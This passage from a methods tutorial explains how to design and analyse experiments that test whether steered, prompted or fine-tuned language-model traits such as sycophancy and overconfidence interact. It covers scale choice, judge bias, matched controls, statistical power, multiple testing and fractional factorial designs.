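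An interaction is worth reporting on two scales when some of the rates are close to 0% or 100%, or when the claim is meant to hold for prompts with a different baseline. Between about 30% and 70%, log-odds are nearly a straight-line function of the rate, so the two scales seldom disagree much. The experimenter should still name one scale as primary before seeing the data, because testing on four scales gives four chances to find the preferred sign. If the interaction has the same sign on every plausible scale, the conclusion is much stronger. In the running example it doesn't, so the experimenter can say at most that the two traits together produce five more endorsements per hundred answers than the sum of their separate effects, not that the traits amplify each other. In a fine-tuning experiment described later, the sign of the interaction also depends on how the response is read out.

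Matching, which Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend, can also help. It means adjusting the conditions so that they start from the same response. The experimenter could choose more blatant falsehoods for the cells with B on, so that the rate before adding A is 30% whether B is on or off. If A then raises the rate to 50% in one case and 60% in the other, its effect is larger in the second case on every order-preserving scale. However, the prompts now differ between the cells, and the difference in A's effect may come from the prompts.

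### Ceilings, floors and coarse scores

Judge scores raise a more basic problem because the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If a trait scores 50 out of 100 with no steering and each of two vectors adds 30, the additive prediction is 110. The judge can give at most 100, which creates a false interaction of −10. A ceiling can also hide a real interaction. With a baseline of 40 and the same two effects, the prediction is exactly 100, so an above-additive effect can't show up, however strong it is. At the floor, the judge may give 0 with neither vector and 0 with either one alone, even if each vector moved the model closer to showing the trait. A positive score with both therefore doesn't prove that each vector has an effect only when the other is present.

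High baselines are common. All nine of the traits that Zeng and colleagues took from work on AI agents, such as resourcefulness, already scored at least 70 in Qwen3-8B, and the strongest steering raised them by only 3.8 points on average. It raised the study's 19 general traits, most of which started lower, by 21.4. Because the agentic traits started so high, we can't tell from these scores whether they had too little room to rise or steering has little effect on them.

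To test for a ceiling or floor, the experimenter should plot all the scores in each cell and count how many sit at the limit. If many do, the best remedy is to weaken both interventions until the joint cell's scores fall mid-scale, or to subtract the vectors instead of adding them when the baseline is high. Censored regression, a statistical remedy, treats a score of 100 as "100 or more". In a simulation by Rohrer and Arslan, a ceiling created an interaction between two variables whose effects were additive, and censored regression removed it. Censored regression only makes sense if the quantity behind the score could go higher. It doesn't suit a share of answers, which can't exceed 100%, because a ceiling there is a property of the response rather than a measurement flaw.

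Coarse scores cause a related error. Suppose the true levels of a trait on a five-point scale are 2.0, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.8, which is additive. A judge that rounds to whole numbers returns 2, 2, 2 and 3, which shows an interaction of one point. Averaging over answers that vary a lot removes most of the rounding error, but it doesn't help if the judge tends to give certain scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that each judge model tended towards certain scores. Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, for example, gave a 4 more often than human raters did.

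The usual remedy is ordinal regression, which assumes a continuous quantity behind the scores and estimates the points on it at which the judge moves from one score to the next. It too removed a false interaction in Rohrer and Arslan's simulation. A simpler check is to turn the scores into yes or no at several cut-offs (2 or more, 3 or more, and so on) and compute the interaction in log-odds at each. If the interaction appears at only one cut-off, the judge's use of that score is a likely cause.

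Judges can also compress the scale without reaching its ends. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared language models with trained human raters on four sets of English essays. On two sets, all eleven judges scored the better essays relatively too low. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth it tended to reverse. In a trait experiment, a judge that scores the best answers too low makes additive traits look below-additive. Sunkavalli's test for this can be used directly in such an experiment. Two people rate a sample of answers from all four cells. The experimenter groups the answers by the first person's ratings, then compares the judge with the second person within each group. If one person's ratings were used for both steps, answers that person happened to overrate would collect in the top group and make the judge look too harsh there.

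A judge that is equally harsh in every cell doesn't bias the interaction, because the interaction adds two cells and subtracts the other two, so a constant shift cancels. Sunkavalli's judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale for Portuguese essays, but even a difference that large cancels if it is the same in every cell. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5 as the judge, the scores fell by 133 points. If the provider updates the judge after an experimenter has scored three of the four cells, the whole shift goes into the interaction estimate. Scoring all the cells together in random order, with a fixed version of the judge, prevents this.

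### When one trait colours the score for another

Judge models, like people, show a halo effect, in which their impression of one trait affects their rating of another. For example, a judge may rate a flattering answer as more overconfident than it is. Whether halo creates an interaction depends on its form. If the judge adds a fifth of the sycophancy score to the overconfidence score, and both traits are otherwise additive, the result is crosstalk but no interaction, because a weighted sum of additive scores is additive. But if the sycophancy score has an interaction of −20, the overconfidence score gains a false interaction of −4. Halo that starts at a threshold is worse because it can create an interaction where none exists. If a judge gives high scores for every bad trait once an answer looks bad enough, and only the joint cell crosses that threshold, the traits will look above-additive.

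Scoring each trait in a separate call reduces halo, which Sunkavalli measured as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after allowing for the quality of the essay. Separate calls lowered the median halo across six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered it in five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main runs to reduce halo too. People also show halo, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had more of it than trained people.

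Scoring each trait in a separate call can't remove halo completely, because the judge still reads the flattery when it scores overconfidence. To test for halo directly, the experimenter can add flattery by hand to answers with a known level of overconfidence and check whether the overconfidence score changes. The test should include both mildly and strongly overconfident answers, because a shift that differs between them would produce a false interaction. Measuring an outcome that needs little judgement, such as which of two options the model picks, avoids most of this problem.

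### Two interventions push harder than one

Adding two steering vectors usually changes the activations more than adding one. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is 1.41 times as long as either, and if they point the same way, it is twice as long. Long vectors damage the text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tuned a separate vector for each writing-style trait, aiming to keep coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. Three ways of combining the tuned vectors for two traits gave coherence scores between 37 and 65.

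Incoherent answers can look like a below-additive interaction. In an extreme case from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the model mostly repeated "it", "just" and "right". Coherence fell by 90 points, and the trait score fell by about 10 although the steering was meant to change it. In the running example, suppose the traits add up to an endorsement rate of 50%, but a fifth of the answers in the joint cell are gibberish and the judge marks them as "no endorsement". The observed rate is then 40%, and the experimenter reports an interaction of −10 points.

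Averaging the vectors instead of summing them keeps the text readable but gives each trait a smaller dose than it had alone. *Creative Collision* (2026) mixed the steering vectors of two film directors. Strong steering towards a single director raised perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) to about 20 for one and 28 for the other, while mixtures stayed at 8 or 9. The paper attributes this difference to the mixed vector being shorter than either original. When Subbiah and colleagues averaged vectors of equal length, coherence was 76 to 97, but trait scores were 20 to 40 points lower than with one vector. Broken text can't be the main cause of that drop, but the smaller doses may account for some of it.

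### Matched controls

The remedy is to fill the empty place in each cell with something that pushes equally hard but doesn't carry the trait. For steering, this is a random vector with the same norm (length) as the vector it replaces. Let v_A and v_B be the trait vectors, each already multiplied by its coefficient, and r_A and r_B random vectors of matching norm:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
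| **A off** | r_A + r_B | r_A + v_B |
| **A on** | v_A + r_B | v_A + v_B |

Every cell now has two vectors. If all effects are additive, the separate effects of r_A and r_B each enter the interaction once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This works only if each random vector is the same in both of its cells. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps each random control fixed in this way across prompts and answer formats. Repeating the experiment with several random pairs guards against a pair that happens to affect the response. The total norm also needs checking, because random vectors are nearly at right angles to the other vectors. If v_A and v_B point in similar directions, their sum in the joint cell still has the largest total norm.

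Vectors of equal norm don't necessarily disrupt a model equally, because it is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also used stricter controls. Raj built some control vectors from the same examples as the real ones, but swapped the "shows the trait" and "doesn't show it" labels at random. Others were random vectors, scaled until they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. Across 109 settings, the real vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all the controls moved it by close to zero. This shows that steering with a single vector does more than disrupt the model, but leaves open whether disruption matters when two vectors act together.

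A persona prompt with two trait sentences is longer than a prompt with one, and it gives the model more instructions to follow. A filler sentence of equal length, such as "The assistant answers questions on many subjects", can replace the missing trait. Fillers should be bland, since "The assistant is helpful" might itself encourage agreement. Comparing the baseline with and without fillers shows whether they have an effect of their own.

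Sentence order matters too, because a model may give more weight to whichever sentence comes last. Suppose adding the two traits' effects predicts a joint rate of 50%, and the measured rate is 60% when eagerness to please comes first and 50% when overconfidence does. The average over both orders is 55%, an interaction of +5 points, but an experimenter who used only one order would report either +10 points or zero. Randomising the order for each prompt avoids this bias. Running every prompt in both orders is better, because it also measures how much the order matters. The fillers should move in the same way, so that each trait sentence is first and last equally often in every cell.

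### Why not discard the incoherent answers?

Deleting broken text before the analysis seems like an easy solution, but it can bias the comparison. More answers usually break in the joint cell, and they are not a random sample. In this invented example, half the prompts are sensitive to steering and half are resistant, and the traits are exactly additive for both kinds:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
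|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive prompts** | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| **Resistant prompts** | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **All prompts** | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose that with both vectors on, half the answers to the sensitive prompts are incoherent, and the experimenter deletes them. Of 100 answers in the joint cell, 25 to sensitive prompts and 50 to resistant prompts remain. They contain 20 + 10 = 30 endorsements, a rate of 40%. Deleting the incoherent answers has created an interaction of −10 points where there was none.

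Averaging within each prompt before averaging across prompts fixes this example, because the sensitive prompts regain their full weight. It doesn't help if the answers that became incoherent would otherwise have differed from the remaining answers to the same prompt, for instance because the steering had affected them most. It also can't help when a prompt has no coherent answers left in some cell. Raj handled that case by dropping whole matched sets. If the answer under positive steering, negative steering or no steering never ended, Raj dropped all three. This removed 12 of 288 sets, all from one of the four models and only when steering against refusal or towards hallucination. Dropping whole sets keeps the prompts identical across conditions, but the result then applies only to prompts whose answers remain usable under the strongest steering.

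The safest course is to lower the coefficients until answers are about equally coherent in all four cells. If some answers are still incoherent, the experimenter should report how many there are in each cell and calculate the lowest and highest interaction the missing answers could produce. In the example, the joint rate is 30% if all 25 deleted answers are counted as "no" and 55% if they are all counted as "yes", so the interaction lies between −20 and +5 points, a range that includes the true value of zero.

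### The baseline after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that have nothing to do with the trait in the training data. It may make answers shorter, or weaken the model's habit of correcting users. Suppose that any fine-tuning of a certain length shifts the response by c, whatever the data, while trait A adds a and trait B adds b with no interaction. One model trains on A, another on B, and a third on both together. With y₀ as the untrained model's rate, the four responses are:

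| Model | Response | Example: y₀ = 10%, a = b = 12 points, c = 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | y₀ | 10% |
| Trained on A | y₀ + a + c | 30% |
| Trained on B | y₀ + b + c | 30% |
| Trained on A and B | y₀ + a + b + c | 42% |

The interaction relative to the untrained model is

(y₀ + a + b + c) − (y₀ + a + c) − (y₀ + b + c) + y₀ = −c

The additive prediction counts the shift twice, once from each single-trait model, but the jointly trained model has it only once. In the example, the additive prediction is 50% and the joint model reaches 42%, so the experimenter finds an interaction of −8 points that doesn't exist. If fine-tuning lowers the response, c is negative and the false interaction is positive. The shift can also hide a real interaction. In the example, a true interaction of +8 points would be measured as zero.

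The solution is a control-trained baseline, a model fine-tuned in the same way on neutral data. Its response is y₀ + c, or 18% in the example, and the interaction becomes 42 − 30 − 30 + 18 = 0. Training must also match in length. If the joint model trains on all of A's data and all of B's, it trains for twice as long as the others, and its shift may be larger. Adding neutral data to the other models' training solves this. The model for A trains on A's data plus an equal amount of neutral data, the model for B trains on B's data plus the same amount, and the control trains on twice that amount.

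When the experimenter trains adapters separately and then adds them together, the sum of two adapters includes the shift twice, so its response is y₀ + a + b + 2c if the shifts add. The untrained model is then the right baseline, and a baseline with a single control adapter would create a false interaction of +c. The shifts may not add when the adapters are large. A design that doesn't depend on this assumption uses two adapters in every cell, with control adapters filling the empty places as random vectors do in a steering experiment. The size of c has to be measured, and one of the fine-tuning experiments discussed later does so with a control adapter.

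## How many prompts, answers and training runs are needed?

A well-controlled experiment can still be too small to detect an interaction. In the running example, 30 answers per cell are enough to detect the main effect of eagerness to please, but detecting its interaction with overconfidence requires about 2,380 per cell.

### The standard error of an interaction

Assume for now that all the answers are independent, for example because each comes from a different prompt. A rate p measured from n answers then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The interaction adds two of the four rates and subtracts the other two. The variances add up either way, so the squared standard error is

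SE² = [p₀₀(1 − p₀₀) + p₁₀(1 − p₁₀) + p₀₁(1 − p₀₁) + p₁₁(1 − p₁₁)] / n

For rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 55%, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.2475 = 0.7575. Its square root is 0.87, so the standard error is 87/√n percentage points, or 8.7 points with 100 answers per cell.

The power of an experiment is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero. An estimate becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the extra 0.84 puts 80% of estimates beyond that threshold. Setting the 5-point interaction equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

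n = 2.80² × 0.7575 / 0.05² ≈ 2,380 answers per cell

The main effect of A is half of (y₁₁ − y₀₁) + (y₁₀ − y₀₀). It combines the same four rates, but the halving cuts the variance to a quarter:

n = 2.80² × (0.7575/4) / 0.225² ≈ 30 answers per cell

The interaction therefore needs about 80 times as many answers. Its standard error is twice as large, which multiplies the number of answers needed by 4, and the interaction is 4.5 times smaller, which multiplies it by about 20.

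With only 30 answers per cell, an experimenter has a 6% chance of finding a significant interaction. The standard error is 16 points, so an estimate reaches significance only if it is at least 31 points in either direction, which is six times the size of the true interaction. About one in five significant estimates also has the wrong sign.

Larger interactions need far fewer answers. The next table keeps the first three rates at 10%, 30% and 30% and changes the fourth.

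| Rate with both traits on | Effect of A when B is on | Interaction | Answers per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +25 points | +5 points | 2,380 |
| 40% | +10 points | −10 points | 590 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 points | 140 |
| 20% | −10 points | −30 points | 60 |

In 1991, Wahlsten published a simple sample-size formula for planned contrasts and two-by-two interactions, and warned that samples large enough to detect main effects are often too small to detect interactions. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, sorted interactions into twelve types by whether the second factor weakens, abolishes or reverses the effect of the first, and by the size of the simple effects. Across 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals, they found that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 0.18, so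 a typical study would miss such an interaction more than four times out of five. In their simulations, measuring the same participants at both levels of one factor raised power by 75% without adding participants.

### The "16 times" rule and the reply to it

In the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, as derived above, and Gelman assumes that it is half as large. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then a quarter of the size, and making up for that takes 4² = 16 times the sample. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times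 too large.

In the MRC CBU tutorial *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, Henson disputes that interactions are inherently harder to detect. Henson simulated a two-by-two experiment with 40 participants and −1/+1 coding, giving both main effects and the interaction the same coefficient. All three had about 35% power. Their standard errors are equal because each coefficient comes from adding and subtracting the same four cells. Henson argues that if interactions are harder to find in practice, it is because they are smaller.

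Both are right, because they measure the interaction in different units. In the running example with 100 answers per cell, the two conventions give these numbers, in percentage points:

| | Main effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Gelman: difference between rates** | 22.5 (standard error 4.4) | 5 (standard error 8.7) |
| **Henson: −1/+1 coefficient** | 11.25 (standard error 2.2) | 1.25 (standard error 2.2) |
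| **Estimate divided by standard error, either way** | 5.2 | 0.57 |

Power depends only on the last row, which is the same under both conventions. Gelman's units double the standard error of the interaction relative to that of the main effect, while Henson's halve the size of the interaction instead. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) write in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* that Yates halved the interaction partly to give it the same precision as the main effects.

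The two disagree about how large an interaction to expect. Equal coefficients in −1/+1 coding mean that the full interaction is twice the main effect, which happens when one trait has no effect unless the other is present. In a follow-up post, Gelman agrees that this case needs no extra data. If a treatment has an effect of 0 in one group and 40 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, and detecting either takes the same sample size. With effects of 10 and 30, the interaction takes 4 times the sample, and with 15 and 25 it takes 16 times. In the running example, where the effects are 20 and 25, it takes 81 times. An experimenter should therefore plan for the smallest interaction that would change a decision, rather than multiply the sample for the main effect by a fixed number.

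### Prompts, answers and judges

The figure of 2,380 assumes a new prompt for every answer. Most experimenters use fewer prompts and sample several answers to each, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Counting them as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation that sends a million packets in a single run, which is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". An experimental unit is the thing to which a treatment is independently applied. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to base sample sizes on the number of independent units, not the number of answers. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every row of data as independent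 would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

To plan an experiment with repeated answers, the experimenter has to split the variance by source. Suppose P prompts all run in all four cells, with K answers per prompt in each cell. The squared standard error of the interaction is then

SE² = (V_prompt + V_answer/K) / P

V_prompt is the variance of the true interaction across prompts. V_answer is the noise from sampling one answer in each of the four cells. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

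The effect of each choice is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the 5-point interaction has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, so V_prompt = 0.04, and V_answer = 0.60. If every cell had its own prompts instead, the prompts' general levels would no longer cancel, and the first term would be about 0.16. These are the numbers of prompts needed for 80% power:

| Answers per prompt in each cell | Prompts per cell, different in each cell | Prompts, the same in all four cells |
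|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,380 | 2,010 |
| 5 | 870 | 500 |
| 10 | 680 | 310 |
| 25 | 570 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 490 | 130 |

With 100 prompts, the experimenter can't reach 80% power however many answers the model gives to each. Going from 1 answer per prompt to 10 greatly reduces the number of prompts needed, but going from 10 to 25 reduces it by only about 110 and raises the number of answers per cell from 3,100 to 5,000. Reusing the same prompts in every cell saves little when there is one answer per prompt, because the noise in single answers is much larger than the other variation. With 25 answers per prompt, it reduces the total number of prompts needed from 2,280 (570 per cell) to 200.

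Recent measurements of the value of repeated answers seem to conflict. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each with two prompt templates. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, because the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers can greatly increase statistical power. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing by problem and averaging over answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

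The two results are consistent. Zhou and colleagues measured one model's score at a time, so the variance included differences in difficulty between problems, which repetition can't remove. Wang compared two models on the same problems, so most of the difficulty cancelled and noise in the answers made up most of the remaining variance. An interaction calculated prompt by prompt is closer to Wang's case. The proportions also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On another programming benchmark, Wang found that answer noise was the larger part of the variance at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller part at 0.2. All of these tests scored answers as correct or incorrect, so the proportions may differ for traits.

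A pilot can settle how many answers to sample. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three answers per problem were enough to estimate the two variances reasonably well. Adapting their formula to an interaction, the best number of answers per prompt is

K = √[(V_answer × cost of a prompt) / (V_prompt × cost of four answers)]

Each set of four answers has one from each cell. With the invented variances, if writing and checking a prompt costs as much as ten sets, K is √(15 × 10) ≈ 12. If it costs only as much as one set, K is about 4. The pilot needs a newly generated answer for every repeat. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a gateway between the researcher and the models had saved earlier responses and returned an identical copy in 99.8% of repeats, which made the noise look like zero.

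The judge also adds noise, partly because it can give the same answer a different verdict on a second reading, even at temperature zero. In Ayyagari (2026), *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the share of verdicts that changed on one benchmark ranged from 0.13% for one judge to almost 10% for another. But this inconsistency largely averages out over many answers, and the choice of prompts mattered more for the precision of the rankings. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers changed a model's score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as judging the same answers again. Extra money is therefore better spent on new answers than on repeated judging.

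More answers don't reduce the error that arises when judges consistently disagree about a condition. Anand had nine judge models score 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration from 0 to 5. Some judges systematically favoured some combinations, and only adding judges reduces this part of the variance. In a trait experiment, a judge might likewise score the joint cell differently from the other judges, for example because of a halo effect. Suppose that judges' estimates of the interaction would differ with a standard deviation of 3 points even after unlimited prompts. A single judge then contributes 3 points to the standard error, but 80% power for a 5-point interaction allows only 1.8 in total. Using four judges reduces the contribution to 1.5. When Anand's judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one, the disagreement almost vanished, but the answer shown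 first won 8.6 percentage points more often. Each pair therefore has to be judged in both orders.

How much of this variance counts depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the experimenter only wants to know whether two traits interact on these particular prompts, V_prompt drops out. Most claims about traits are broader, covering other prompts and other wordings of the traits. An experiment with one sentence for eagerness to please and one for overconfidence measures the interaction between those two sentences, and even ten thousand answers won't show whether other wordings behave the same way. Experimenters therefore need several wordings of each trait. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,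 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats prompt wording as a source of variance that shrinks only when researchers average over different wordings.

### In fine-tuning, the unit is the training run

Two models fine-tuned on the same data can behave differently because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines these choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A range of 0.09 among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04.

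A claim about what training on a trait does, rather than about one particular trained model, therefore needs several runs. Suppose the experimenter trains r models in each of four arms (control, A, B, and both), and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the interaction is

√(4 × 4²/r) = 8/√r points

For 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction, the standard error of the interaction has to be 10/2.80 = 3.57 points, which takes five training runs per arm. The experimenter also has to estimate the standard deviation from these few runs, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the number to six per arm, or 24 runs in total. A 5-point interaction would take about 20 runs per arm. These figures do not include the additional noise from prompts and answers.

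With a single run per arm, the standard error is 8 points even if the experimenter tests each model on a million prompts. The data also can't show how much runs vary. Single runs are common because training is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each and explains that using several seeds for all 104 combinations would have required much more computing time. It acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variability between runs.

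### Split-plot designs

Agricultural researchers can't easily irrigate one square metre and leave the next one dry, but they can plant different varieties side by side. They therefore irrigate whole plots and divide each plot into smaller ones for the varieties. This split-plot design suits experiments in which one trait is hard to set and the other is easy.

Suppose fine-tuning sets eagerness to please (A) and a persona prompt sets overconfidence (B). The experimenter trains r models on A and r control models, tests each model with and without the persona prompt, and subtracts the rate without the prompt from the rate with it. The interaction is the average difference in the models trained on A minus the average difference in the control models.

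If one run's model endorses more false claims in general, its rates with and without the persona prompt both rise, and the increase cancels in the subtraction. Only variation in the effect of the persona prompt remains. If that effect has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the standard error of the interaction is √(2 × 4²/r) = 5.7/√r. Detecting a 10-point interaction then takes three runs per arm, or four after the small-sample correction, for a total of 8 runs instead of 24. Henson's simulations show the same advantage. When each participant experienced both levels of one factor but only one level of the other, the interaction had the same power as the within-participant factor and more than the between-participant factor.

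The main effect of the fine-tuned trait gains much less, because it still compares different training runs. The simplest way to account for this in the analysis is to reduce each model to one number, its change under the persona prompt, and compare the two groups of numbers with a t-test. Treating every answer as independent would ignore the variation between runs.

The trick doesn't work if fine-tuning sets both traits, because every cell then needs its own trained models. Testing each model on more prompts still takes little compute, but it can't replace training runs.

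### Testing many pairs

An experimenter who tests many pairs of traits will find some interactions by chance. A steering study discussed later has 19 traits, which form 171 pairs. Even if every pair were exactly additive, testing each at the 5% level would give about 9 false positives on average (171 × 0.05).

Interaction estimates can also share errors, because all 171 use the same baseline, y₀. If the measured baseline is 3 points too high by chance, all 171 estimates rise by 3 points, and many pairs may look above-additive. Each single-trait cell is also used in 18 estimates, so it makes sense to collect many more answers for the baseline and the single-trait cells than for any one pair.

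The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each pair's p-value then has to be below 0.05/171 = 0.0003, and keeping the same power takes about 2.5 times as many answers. Lin recommends the Holm procedure for a small set of comparisons named in advance. It tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni level, the next at 0.05/170, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.

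For a broad search, Lin suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported pairs. In the usual method, the experimenter ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below 0.05 × rank/171, and reports that pair and every pair before it. If this flags 20 pairs, about one is likely to be false, which is acceptable if a second experiment will check them.

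That second experiment needs new data, because the largest effects in a search are usually overestimates. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade with each other, the four largest effects from single answers averaged +229 units. With three new answers per cell, the average fell to +37.6, with an interval from −34 to +109. Single answers were unreliable even at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps randomness low.

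### When to stop collecting data

Testing after each batch of answers and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, that chance is about 14% instead of 5%. Fixing the number of prompts in advance avoids the problem. A stopping rule based on precision avoids it almost entirely, because the result itself has little influence on when the experiment ends. Lin, for example, suggests continuing until the 95% confidence interval for an average score reaches ±0.2 on a five-point scale. For an interaction, the experimenter could add prompts until the interval reaches ±3 points.

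Some methods let the experimenter test after every batch. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (Yu, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The experimenter multiplies the e-values from successive batches and may stop as soon as the product reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens at most 5% of the time, no matter how often the experimenter checks. Yu and colleagues tried the method on a language model prompt experiment. Unusually, their null hypothesis is that the treatments have an effect of at least a set size. A claim of additivity needs a null hypothesis of this kind, because stopping early then means concluding that the effect is negligible.

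### Showing that traits add up

A nonsignificant interaction doesn't show that two traits add up, since a small experiment will usually miss an interaction even if there is one. Even large studies can be vague about whether effects add up. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. The trial's report states that the effects on deaths "appeared to be additive", but gives no details of an interaction.

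In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the interaction is large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest interaction that would be too small to matter. To conclude that the interaction is negligible, the experimenter must reject both the hypothesis that it is above the margin and the hypothesis that it is below minus the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits.

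The six invented prompts in the earlier example gave an interaction of 5 points with a standard error of 2.6. The 90% interval runs from −0.2 to +10.2 points. The interaction is not significant, but an equivalence test also does not show that it is smaller than 5 points, or even 10, because the interval extends past both margins.

If two traits are exactly additive, with rates of 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the bracket in the standard error formula is 0.76. The number of independent answers per cell for 80% power is

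n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.76 / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided tests. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the test can fail on either side, so each side may fail only 10% of the time. A margin of 5 points needs about 2,600 answers per cell, slightly more than detecting a 5-point interaction. A margin of 2 points needs more than 16,000. If the true interaction is 2 points rather than zero, showing that it is below 5 points takes about 5,200 answers per cell.

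The margin must be based on the decision the experiment will inform and set before the data are in. For example, a developer who would accept five more endorsements per hundred answers can use a margin of 5 percentage points. A large experiment may find an interaction that is statistically significant but inside the margin, such as 2 points with a 90% interval from 1 to 3. In that case the traits interact, but too weakly to matter for the decision.

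## How many traits can be tested without running every combination?

Going from five traits to ten raises the number of cells in a full factorial from 32 to 1,024, but the number of pairs only from 10 to 45. If interactions among three or more traits are negligible, a regression for ten traits has only 56 coefficients (a constant, 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions), which an experimenter can estimate without running all 1,024 cells.

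Reduced designs assume that only a few of the possible effects are large, which is called effect sparsity, and that interactions are smaller when they involve more factors. In *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, Box and Hunter (1961) argued that interactions among three or more factors are often negligible when the response varies smoothly. They treated this as a working hypothesis to be checked as results come in.

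### Building a half fraction

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the full factorial. Suppose that a developer wants to test eagerness to please (A), overconfidence (B), warmth (C), humour (D) and formality (E) in 16 cells instead of 32. The steps are:

1. List all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, with −1 for off and +1 for on.
2. Multiply the four codes in each row.
3. Use the product as the code for E.

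These are five of the 16 rows:

| A | B | C | D | E = ABCD | Traits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | E |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | A |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | A, B, E |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | A, B, C |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | all five |

The complete list has five cells with one trait on, ten with three, and one with all five. Setting E to the opposite of the product gives the other half of the factorial: the baseline, the ten pairs and the five sets of four.

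Because the code for E equals the product ABCD in every row, no analysis of these 16 cells can separate the effect of E from the four-way interaction of A, B, C and D. The two effects are aliased. To find the other aliases, multiply both sides of E = ABCD by E. Any code times itself is +1, so the left side becomes a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I:

I = ABCDE

Multiplying the defining relation, I = ABCDE, by any effect and deleting letters that appear twice gives that effect's alias. Multiplying by A gives A = BCDE, and by AB gives AB = CDE. So each main effect is aliased with the four-way interaction of the other traits, and each pairwise interaction with the three-way interaction of the other three.

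### What an aliased estimate contains

A smaller fraction shows what aliasing does to the numbers. The earlier three-trait example had invented rates for all eight combinations of A, B and C. The half fraction with C = AB keeps only four: 30% with A alone, 30% with B alone, 20% with C alone and 75% with all three. The estimated effect of warmth is the average with C on minus the average with C off:

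(20 + 75)/2 − (30 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points

Using all eight cells gives a main effect of 15 points. The extra 2.5 points in this design's estimate are half of the 5-point interaction between A and B. The error can be much larger. If warmth had no effect and the interaction were 30 points, this design would still estimate warmth's effect at 15 points.

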